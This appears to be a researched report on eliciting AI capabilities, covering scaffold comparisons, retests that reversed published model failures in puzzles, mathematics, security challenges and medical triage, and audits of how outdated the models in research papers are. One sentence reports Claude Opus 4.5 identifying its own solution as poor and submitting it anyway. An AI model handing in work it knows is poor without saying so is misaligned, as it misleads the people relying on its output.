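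METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether two models had longer time horizons in those tools than in METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. To see whether the differences could be chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so there was no sign of a difference. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which if anything favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

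METR also checked whether its test had put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. Its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code near the limit of eight million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million in a new run barely changed its time horizon.

The commercial scaffolds may have gained little because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more "if you want", though no user was there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra prompting could improve both scaffolds moderately, so even this comparison may understate their performance.

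METR tested the ordinary GPT-5 rather than OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in the Codex scaffold. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect. The result therefore doesn't rule out a substantial advantage for a model and scaffold that one company has developed together.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models in several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. They compare that saving with about two years of price declines for AI models. Claude models also did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

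Scaffolds even explained more of the variation in scores than models did. Gundlach and colleagues first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then checked whether adding the model or the scaffold improved the prediction more. That method may understate the model's importance, because better models often cost more and accounting for cost first removes part of the difference between them. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

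The two studies conflict less than they seem. METR compared general scaffolds with commercial ones under generous token budgets, while much of Gundlach and colleagues' evidence concerns specialised scaffolds and cost. A good general scaffold can nearly match a commercial one on METR's tasks and still be wasteful, or lack something another task requires.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others, but on ScienceAgentBench it helped every model. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing a model with several scaffolds and taking the best score to measure its maximum capability.

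METR's result is good evidence against a general lag in its own estimates for models from 2025, but weaker evidence about late 2026. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt the two to each other, which outsiders couldn't easily match. If that is happening, the gap could widen with each new model, and METR would need to repeat its comparison to notice.

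### How the AI Security Institute elicits capabilities

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK institute tries to avoid such gaps. Its researchers may change the prompt, add tools, choose among several answers, build a scaffold or have several copies of a model criticise one another. Their checklist includes establishing a baseline, deciding how to analyse the results, running a small pilot, guarding against test material leaking into their preparation, and fixing glaring failures before drawing conclusions.

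AISI's researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures. If they published only the successes, readers would also overestimate how much a new prompt or scaffold usually adds. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published since, contains its working methods and parts of its software, so other testers can build on them.

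The UK also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that test AI. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers always grade models in the same way, but lets the prompts differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers should record every change they make and its effect, because repeated adjustment can also fit the prompt too closely to the test and make a model look better than it is.

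AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different kinds of attacker could achieve. Attackers vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computation they can afford. Almost anyone can copy a better prompt, but a scaffold that coordinates several models takes programming skill and money.

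## Which reported failures were reversed when others repeated the test?

A better prompt or scaffold can overturn a published failure. A retest reverses a reported failure if the same model, or one of the same generation, succeeds at the same task with only the configuration changed. A newer model's success does not count as a reversal, because the original finding may have been correct for the model tested.

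A reversed verdict is evidence that the first test was too weak, while an overtaken one is evidence that models improved and is no reason to fault the people who ran the first test. Counting retests that used a different model from the same generation makes the evidence for a reversal weaker, but companies change and retire models so quickly that requiring the same model would exclude a lot of useful retests. The scoring also has to stay the same, and few retests meet all these conditions exactly.

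### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in 2022, describes absurd questions that Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and a colleague put to GPT-3. The model answered that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017, and that a violin would break into four parts if someone dropped a jelly bean on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea, and concluded that there were no concepts behind its fluent text. The article doesn't state the model's settings or whether any instructions came before the questions.

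Rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, responded with the "yo be real" prompt mentioned earlier, which Willison shared more widely in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. According to rictic, the prompt often let GPT-3 tell nonsense questions from questions about real events.

The blogger Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 would give a number when asked how many eyes the sun has. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the model was predicting what the AI in the conversation would say, whether or not that was correct. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested Cammarata's version of the prompt with more examples and counted the results. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected had no knowable answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

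Those counts slightly overstate how well GPT-3 did. At first it dismissed a question about how a hard drive works, probably because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. It answered properly once the prompt included sensible "How" questions, and the count of 29 includes this as a success. GPT-3 also kept dismissing sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, which resembled one of the nonsense examples.

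Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, and so ran the test described earlier. For example, GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense a question about whether there are as many muses as planets, though the question is merely odd and has a clear answer. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

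These tests reverse the narrow claim that GPT-3 couldn't recognise nonsense, but they don't reverse Hofstadter's observation about how it behaved by default, because every successful prompt warned GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense. A warning makes the task easier for people too. A student told to look out for trick questions will catch more of them, but will also mistake some ordinary questions for tricks.

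### Meta's security tests

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and reported that the models "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark". Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. Models had to answer in a fixed format without first writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand's system, Project Naptime, let models reason, use software tools and take up to 16 steps, and it checked each answer automatically.

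Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt as well, so the effect of the new setup can be separated from the effect of extra attempts. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1.00 is a perfect result:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
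| The same, without an unintended easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Repeating the buffer overflow test clearly reversed the reported failure. Meta had reported a score of 0.05, but the same model did far better in one attempt with Naptime than in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

The result on the second test is less clear. Google's announcement compared 0.76 with an earlier top score of 0.24, but Meta had reported only 0.16 for GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects crashes more consistently, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt to 0.32. With one attempt, Naptime added only 0.04 more. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the problems had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime to 0.55. With 20 attempts in both setups, Naptime's advantage on the corrected test was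 0.23, less than half the gain Google announced.

Meta had also predicted that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. The retest doesn't contradict that prediction. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models had to improve substantially before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work.

### The InterCode-CTF benchmark

InterCode-CTF has 100 practice challenges at high-school level, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. Its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 challenges it used, or about 30%, and suggested that the model's ability in this area was low.

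Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 95% with fairly simple changes (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*). The original setup gave a model ten turns per challenge, showed it only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Models often found the hidden text but ran out of turns before submitting it, a spurious failure in ARC Evals' sense. Palisade let the model see its whole history and more of each result, gave it up to 30 turns, installed more software, and prompted it to plan and reason before acting.

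The 95% doesn't fit the criterion neatly, because the published failures concerned GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 and Palisade's best agent used neither. It combined GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early reasoning model that wrote the plan. The closest comparison is between Palisade's own results for GPT-4o on the 85 challenges it kept:

| Setup | Attempts allowed | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 1 | 26 of 85 |
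| Original setup | 10 | 43 of 85 |
| Palisade's agent, with GPT-4o also writing the plan | 5 | 79 of 85 |
| Palisade's agent, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 of 85 |

GPT-4o solved nearly twice as many challenges with five attempts in the new setup as with ten in the old one. Both results came from the same model, so a better model can't explain the gain. It probably doesn't explain much of the difference from the earlier GPT-4 result either, because GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 challenges when Palisade ran it in the original setup with one attempt, more than GPT-4o did.

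The remaining doubts are about the test itself. Palisade excluded 15 challenges, mostly because they needed websites that no longer worked. Some answers may also have been in the training data, since a model occasionally submitted the answer to a different challenge. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy. GPT-4o would have had the same memorised answers in the original setup, so memorisation alone can't explain the gain. But more turns and attempts may have given it more chances to recall them.

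### GPT-4o on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually three, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created the test, argued that "even children can do them but LLMs cannot", and took this as evidence that language models can't learn anything new while they answer. The scores seemed to support him. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on the test, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-4o with a standard prompt solved 9% of the 400 public puzzles and 5% of a less exposed set.

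Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, got the same model to solve 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles. The method had five steps:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and in several text forms, including a list of the differences between the two grids in a pair.
2. Have it reason about the rule and write a short program that applies it, and repeat this about 5,000 times.
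3. Run every program on the example pairs and pick the 12 most promising.
4. Show GPT-4o what these programs actually produced and ask it to correct them, about 3,000 times in total.
5. Run the programs that get every example right on the new grid, and submit the three most common answers.

Each puzzle includes examples, so the model's user can check an attempt without knowing the answer in advance. Counting the best of thousands of attempts is therefore fairer here than on a question with no way to recognise a good answer.

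Generating many programs per puzzle wasn't enough by itself. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, the simplest prompt solved 25% of the puzzles and the best one 30%, and each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Combining four prompts raised the score to 37%, and the correction step raised it to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that, without corrections, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and the simplest about 1.5 million.

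With a sample of 100 puzzles, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true figure for the public set could easily be 42% or 58%. ARC Prize later credited Greenblatt with 43% for a version that wrote 2,048 programs per task. All of these figures are far above 9%, so the reversal on this task is large.

What this result shows about GPT-4o is more debatable. Greenblatt spent six days designing the method and used over 1,000 times as much computation per problem as earlier work on the test. ARC Prize pointed out that a brute-force search without AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI, though it would need over 100 million programs per task. Greenblatt argued that a few thousand programs would almost never include a correct one unless the model already had a good idea of the rule, and that this requires some learning from the examples. Both points seem right. GPT-4o narrowed the search by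 a factor of more than 10,000, but a person decided to use a search, and ordinary code checked the programs.

GPT-4o still failed on half of the sample. Greenblatt attributed some of these failures to poor vision, since the model couldn't read the colours in grids larger than 12 by 12, and some to careless programming. He also called it "very dumb" and thought a smart person with only the text version of the puzzles would do much better. An ordinary user who pasted one of these puzzles into a chat should still have expected GPT-4o to get it wrong.

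### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six very difficult problems for school pupils, who must write complete proofs. After the 2025 contest, MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 31.6%, too low for a bronze medal. The test was careful, as the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one for human graders to mark.

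Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported that the same model solved five of the six problems when it had to check and correct its own work. The model first wrote a solution and tried to improve it. A second prompt told it to grade the proof strictly, listing critical errors and gaps in the argument without fixing them. The model then revised the proof, and the grading and revision repeated. Huang and Yang accepted a proof only if it passed the check five times. They ran the procedure several times on each problem, without web search, code or other tools.

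Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did better mainly because it could use more reasoning tokens in total. It was limited to 32,768 per request, and on the first draft it nearly always used them all. Each of MathArena's 32 attempts started from scratch under that limit, while each round of checking continued from an existing proof with a new allowance. The same procedure raised Grok 4 from 21.4% and GPT-5 from 38.1% to five problems out of six, so the improvement wasn't specific to one company's model.

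Huang and Yang report 85.7%. Solving five of six problems would be 83.3%, but 85.7% matches 36 of the contest's 42 marks, so the sixth proof may have earned one mark. None of the three models solved all six problems.

Critics could reasonably ask whether the people who designed the procedure also helped with the mathematics. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the prompt for writing a solution contains instructions to be rigorous and honest about gaps, but no hints about any particular problem. Stronger evidence comes from MathArena, which tried the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition that took place after Huang and Yang had published their code. With the procedure, the model scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Without it, the model scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd.

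That makes this the best-supported reversal of the five so far. The people who had reported the original failure tested the method themselves, on problems that neither the model nor the method's designers could have seen. But the paper doesn't give a fixed number of runs per problem, so readers can't tell how much computation the improvement took.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

A dispute from 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a retest has reversed a reported failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on written cases over three days in January. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they reported that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

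The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It also instructed the product to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The team's log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family.

The 52% covers 64 answers about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and in five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It never made this mistake in 128 answers about four emergencies that were more obvious, such as a stroke.

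Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) that the exam format caused the failures. They tested five leading models on 17 cases of their own, and the models did 6.4 points better when the prompts read like a patient's messages and didn't require a letter as the answer. On the asthma case, three models chose the right letter in at most 24% of attempts but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. These results seemed to reverse the reported failure.

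The team then ran a more careful test and withdrew the general claim. They used the original study's cases, kept every medical fact the same and changed one part of the format at a time. Across six models, they found:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Overall accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
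| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now made the result worse, mostly because of how the researchers turned prose into a score. In the third row, every answer that counted as under-triage received a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or symptoms got worse. The language models that graded the answers had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. A letter is easier to score but omits that kind of advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability".

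The retest doesn't reverse the original result by the criterion used here. The retest team couldn't use ChatGPT Health in their region, and the models they tested through the API were mostly larger than GPT-5-mini. The 17% and 52% figures also aren't directly comparable, because the original figure includes versions of each case that varied details such as the patient's race and obstacles to getting care. On the four basic versions that the retest used, ChatGPT Health itself had chosen too low a level only once.

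The retest shows that 52% isn't a stable estimate of how often AI misses emergencies. With the same six models, the rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. Three-fifths of the free-text answers depended on information the model didn't have yet, and over a third included a question for the patient. A single-message test can't measure what the model would recommend after the patient replies.

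### Verdicts that a newer model overtook

A verdict based on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American team for the IMO, became outdated in a different way. Huang and Yang cite an evaluation in which the leading models struggled to write rigorous proofs for its problems and often made logical errors. After the IMO that summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance announced strong results from newer systems. The evaluation was right about the models it tested, but by August its verdict no longer applied to the best AI available.

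ARC Prize gave o1-preview the same prompt it had used for GPT-4o, and the score on the public ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 9% to 21%. That gain came from a newer model, so it doesn't count as a reversal of GPT-4o's reported failure. Greenblatt had already reversed that failure by getting 50% from GPT-4o itself. Someone who saw only the two ARC Prize scores would have concluded that solving a fifth of the puzzles required a new generation of model.

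The distinction is less clear when a new model does by itself what testers used to add. O1-preview writes out long reasoning before it answers, and it took 70 hours to work through the 400 public puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. Part of its advantage therefore came from extra computation, which a tester could have given GPT-4o in another form.

A reported failure can seem to have been overcome only by newer models because nobody retested the old one. Huang and Yang's checking procedure more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the IMO, so it might also have helped the models that struggled with the American olympiad. Few people have a reason to retest an old model once a better one is available. The count of known reversals is therefore probably too low, although publication bias pushes it up.

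### Why successful retests are easier to find

Getting a model to solve a supposedly impossible task makes a good story, but someone who tries for a weekend and fails usually has nothing to publish. The original verdict then stands, with no record that it survived a challenge.

Selective publication can make reported failures look far more reversible than they are. Suppose people retest 100 reported failures, of which 20 are reversible. If they publish 80% of the reversals but only 10% of the confirmations, readers will see 16 reversals and eight confirmations. Two-thirds of the published retests will be reversals, although the true rate is one in five. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so the share of famous failures that someone later reversed is a poor guide to how many failures are reversible.

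Retesters also choose which tests to repeat. Glazunov and Brand picked a test that didn't let models reason, and Turtayev and colleagues picked one that cut results to 500 characters. Such visible faults make a reversal likely. A failure from a well-designed test with a large budget would probably be harder to reverse, though the MathArena result shows that it can happen.

Published gains can also be too large. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks while measuring it on the same 85 challenges, so some of its choices may have suited those challenges by luck. Greenblatt reduced this risk by developing the method on other puzzles and reporting the score on a separate sample. MathArena almost eliminated it by testing on a new competition. These differences in method are a better reason to trust one reversal over another than the size of the gain.

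### How much of the work did the model do?

A retest can succeed because people have done part of the task. The more specific their contribution is to the task, the less the result supports a claim about what the model itself can do. This may not matter for practical purposes, since a company that wants puzzles solved can use Greenblatt's program just as it can use GPT-4o.

One test of the contribution is whether the same help works on new problems without further human effort. Huang and Yang's procedure passed this test on the university competition. It supplied a routine that any careful mathematician follows, and the model produced both the proofs and the criticisms. The tools in Project Naptime are similarly general, and a human expert would expect to have them.

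Greenblatt's method works on new ARC-AGI puzzles but not on other kinds of task, because the text versions of the grids and the worked examples in the prompt are specific to the test. Greenblatt warned that such work could raise ARC-AGI scores enormously without helping on more realistic and important tasks. The prompts meant to make GPT-3 reject nonsense questions were the least dependable, because when the questions changed, it began to reject sensible ones and people had to keep adding examples.

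The original testers can contribute to a failure in the same way. If they forbid reasoning or end a run after ten turns, they make the task harder than the one readers have in mind. So a tester who objects that a scaffold solves too much of the task for the model should also explain why the original restrictions were reasonable.

### Failures that held up

Some reported failures persisted despite serious attempts to reverse them. "The Illusion of Thinking" reported that models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, and models from 2025 still broke down at around eight disks when others ruled out the output limit as an explanation. Four of Palisade's 85 challenges also remained unsolved. Turtayev and colleagues built a more elaborate agent for the leftover challenges that tried several approaches in parallel, but it did no better than the simpler design.

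The asthma case is harder to interpret. When the patient's message described only symptoms, the six models in the retest recommended the emergency department immediately in four of 12 runs with the original prompt, two of 12 with patient wording and a letter answer, and none with patient wording and a free-text answer. The low ratings persisted in every format, but they may not be mistakes, because the doctor who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences.

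At first sight, GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure on Meta's buffer overflow test also held up. With 20 attempts, the model scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, while GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.20 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complicated set of tools. We would expect these results if the limit lay in GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, because the same help greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score.

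But they also noticed that their prompt never told the models to look for a vulnerability, which seemed to hold the smaller ones back. When they added a sentence telling the models to look for one, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly but reported no score for it with the new sentence.

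## How far behind the best models is published research?

Few published failures are retested, so most readers rely on the original paper and whichever model it used. *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, measures how far those models were behind the best ones available. A search of OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, found 112,303 records of papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The paper covers medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning, with a sixth category for everything else.

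For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the strongest model tested and compared it with the best public model at the time:

gap = index score of the best public model on the test date − index score of the paper's strongest model

Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap to the best models could be calculated, the median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and only 17% had a gap of zero.

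### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because the leading models all end up scoring near the top. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this tends to happen within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. If models A and B both have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a hard one, B's two scores make it possible to estimate how A compares with C.

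The method is a form of item response theory, which Jo and Wilson applied to individual questions. It estimates an ability c for each model, along with a difficulty d and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that

expected score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's developers set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning at 150.

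The median gap is therefore about half the distance between those two models. *Frontier Lag* compares it with the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0, to Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9:

10.45 / (149.9 − 142.0) ≈ 1.3

When GPT-5 was the best model, a researcher with the median gap of 10.45 points would have tested a model scoring 139.55. That is about as strong as GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, which Epoch AI puts at 138.81 with high reasoning effort. The best public models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is about ten months of progress.

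The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the spacing of its points depends on modelling assumptions. Ten points near the top may not mean the same difference in ability as ten points lower down. This makes the size of the gap less certain but has little effect on the order of the models. Across 53 models, the index correlated at 0.93 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers.

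### How firm is the 10-point gap?

The audit's most serious weakness is that most of its test dates are guesses. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those included a test date. For the rest, they assumed a test date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming an earlier test date makes the gap smaller, because the tested model is compared with weaker competitors.

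They also had to decide which model a paper meant by "ChatGPT" when it gave no version. The main analysis assumes GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing either assumption has a large effect:

| Assumption | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Testing took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Testing took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that state a usable test date | 3.52 |
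| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the strongest OpenAI model in the app at the time | 2.21 |

The papers that give a date have almost the same median gap as the whole set under the one-year assumption. Perhaps researchers typically take a year to publish rather than six months, in which case the main figure is much too high. But papers that give a date may differ from the rest in other ways. Of the medical papers, 28% gave one, compared with only 5% of the programming papers, and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully.

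The assumption about ChatGPT probably inflates the gap too. Among 189 papers whose full text named the model, Gringras and Salahshoor found that the assumption overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none. The last row of the table understates the gap because it assumes that everyone used the best paid option, when many people test whatever the free app gives them.

A third problem, in how the papers were coded, probably makes the gap look smaller. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, read the titles and abstracts, chose which papers to include and extracted the details. When two people independently coded a sample, their agreement on each paper's main model was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plan required a pause if agreement was below 0.80, but the work went ahead. To identify the main model, the audit instead uses a mechanical rule that picks the strongest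 one listed. In the hand-coded sample, the median gap was 9.75 points under this rule and 12.63 under the final human choices.

The median paper was behind the best models under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and also when they switched to Chatbot Arena or Artificial Analysis' index. Their estimates of the median gap ranged from about two months of progress to more than a year.

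### Is the gap growing?

The gap between the best models and those in published papers widened by an average of 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75–4.45). Since the best models gained about 12.5 points a year, those in papers gained roughly eight. Researchers were therefore moving to better models more slowly than companies released them.

The gap varied widely around the average, with a median of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. The dip probably reflects the use of GPT-4, which was the most common main model in papers from 2024 and was still at or near the top when many of their authors tested it. In papers from early 2026, the most common model was GPT-4o, which was by then nearly two years old. Because the gap has changed so unevenly, it would be unwise to project four points a year into the future.

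Publication delay adds to the gap that readers face. A paper that tested the best model in the world and took 180 days to appear would be about six points behind on publication day:

12.5 × 180 / 365 ≈ 6.2

The 14.84 points in the table are roughly the median gap at publication, because that row compares each paper's model with the best one available that day. The gap keeps growing after publication, while people are still citing the paper.

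Journal articles had a median gap of 12.63 points, compared with 2.91 for arXiv preprints, which are posted without waiting for peer review. The true gap for preprints is probably larger, because the audit assumed a 180-day delay after testing and many preprints appear much sooner. Slow journals may therefore explain less of the difference than they seem to. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much of the lag comes from peer review, cost or lack of access.

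### Age, tier and unreported settings

*Frontier Lag* separates three ways a paper can fall short. The model may be old, it may be a weaker member of its family, or the paper may not report the settings. The index gap measures only the first two, so a paper that tested the best model with reasoning switched off would have a gap of zero.

A paper has a tier gap if it tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available and the two models were released within 90 days of each other, as with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The median gap among the 4,014 such papers was 12.63 points, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends on one release date and on the choice of index. Of these papers, 2,588 pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart according to the audit's data. OpenAI dates GPT-4 a day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower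 the median to 8.54. On Artificial Analysis' index, the median is zero.

The figures on unreported settings don't depend on an index. Among papers with a full text available and a model to which the setting applied, Gringras and Salahshoor found:

| Detail | Share of full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| How the authors prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
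| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning-capable models specified whether reasoning was on. A missing detail doesn't prove that the test was poor. Some authors who don't mention tools may have provided them, though most probably didn't. Readers can't tell which did, so they can't judge whether a model that failed would still fail with a better setup.

### How 80.8% becomes 9.9%

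To illustrate how several shortfalls might combine, *Frontier Lag* starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, with its highest reasoning setting. It then takes away nine advantages one at a time and multiplies the shares of performance that remain. The paper gives these figures for four of the steps, and the last row follows from its total:

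| Step | Share kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Lower tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |
| Five other steps together | 0.42 | None |

0.90 × 0.88 × 0.53 × 0.69 × 0.42 ≈ 0.12

After all nine steps, about 12% of the original performance is left, which is a score of 9.9%. No one obtained that score in a test. Only the first three steps, which lower the score to about 34%, are based on direct measurements with the benchmark. The other six are estimates based on similar experiments.

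Each of the four steps with a named figure also changes the model, so the table can't isolate the effect of the setting. This is clearest in the "no tools" step, where the 0.69 comes from comparing two companies' models in the same scaffold, without removing tools from either.

Multiplying the shares also assumes that each loss is the same whatever else is missing. But much of a scaffold's value comes from the tools it provides, so a weaker scaffold reduces performance less when the model has no tools. Longer reasoning may also make up for a poor prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these problems and offer the calculation only as an illustration. It does show how small losses compound. If nine independent shortfalls each reduce performance by 10%, only 39% of it remains.

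### Do negative results come from older models?

Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions about AI were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 further away. They had expected the negative papers to be further behind, as they should be if scepticism came mainly from testing outdated models. In journals the negative papers were slightly further behind, while among arXiv preprints they were closer. The study made 14 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so those differences are weak evidence.

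The audit therefore gives no reason to dismiss negative findings as a group. Testing an outdated model doesn't make a result false, and a newer model might fail at the same task. The audit didn't rerun any of the tests. But even if both kinds of paper are equally out of date, negative findings are a less reliable guide to current AI than positive ones. If an old model succeeded at a task, a stronger one probably will too, but an old model's failure doesn't show whether a stronger one would also fail.

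### Medical research

Two other audits covered only medicine, and each addressed a different question. In a review summarised in *Frontier Lag*, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how realistic the tests were. They identified 4,609 evaluations from January 2022 to September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised controlled trials. OpenAI made nearly two-thirds of the models tested.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the age of the models studied, not their capability. It mapped 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed and, where the title or abstract named a model, counted the time from the newest model's release to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. Some increase was inevitable because discontinued models keep aging.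 If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached 33 months. Their move to newer models offset a little over half of that increase.

This lag includes publication delay, which *Frontier Lag* tries to exclude from its main figure. The two studies also use different databases and measures, so their shared finding that research is falling further behind is more convincing than either result alone, though neither study replicates the other.

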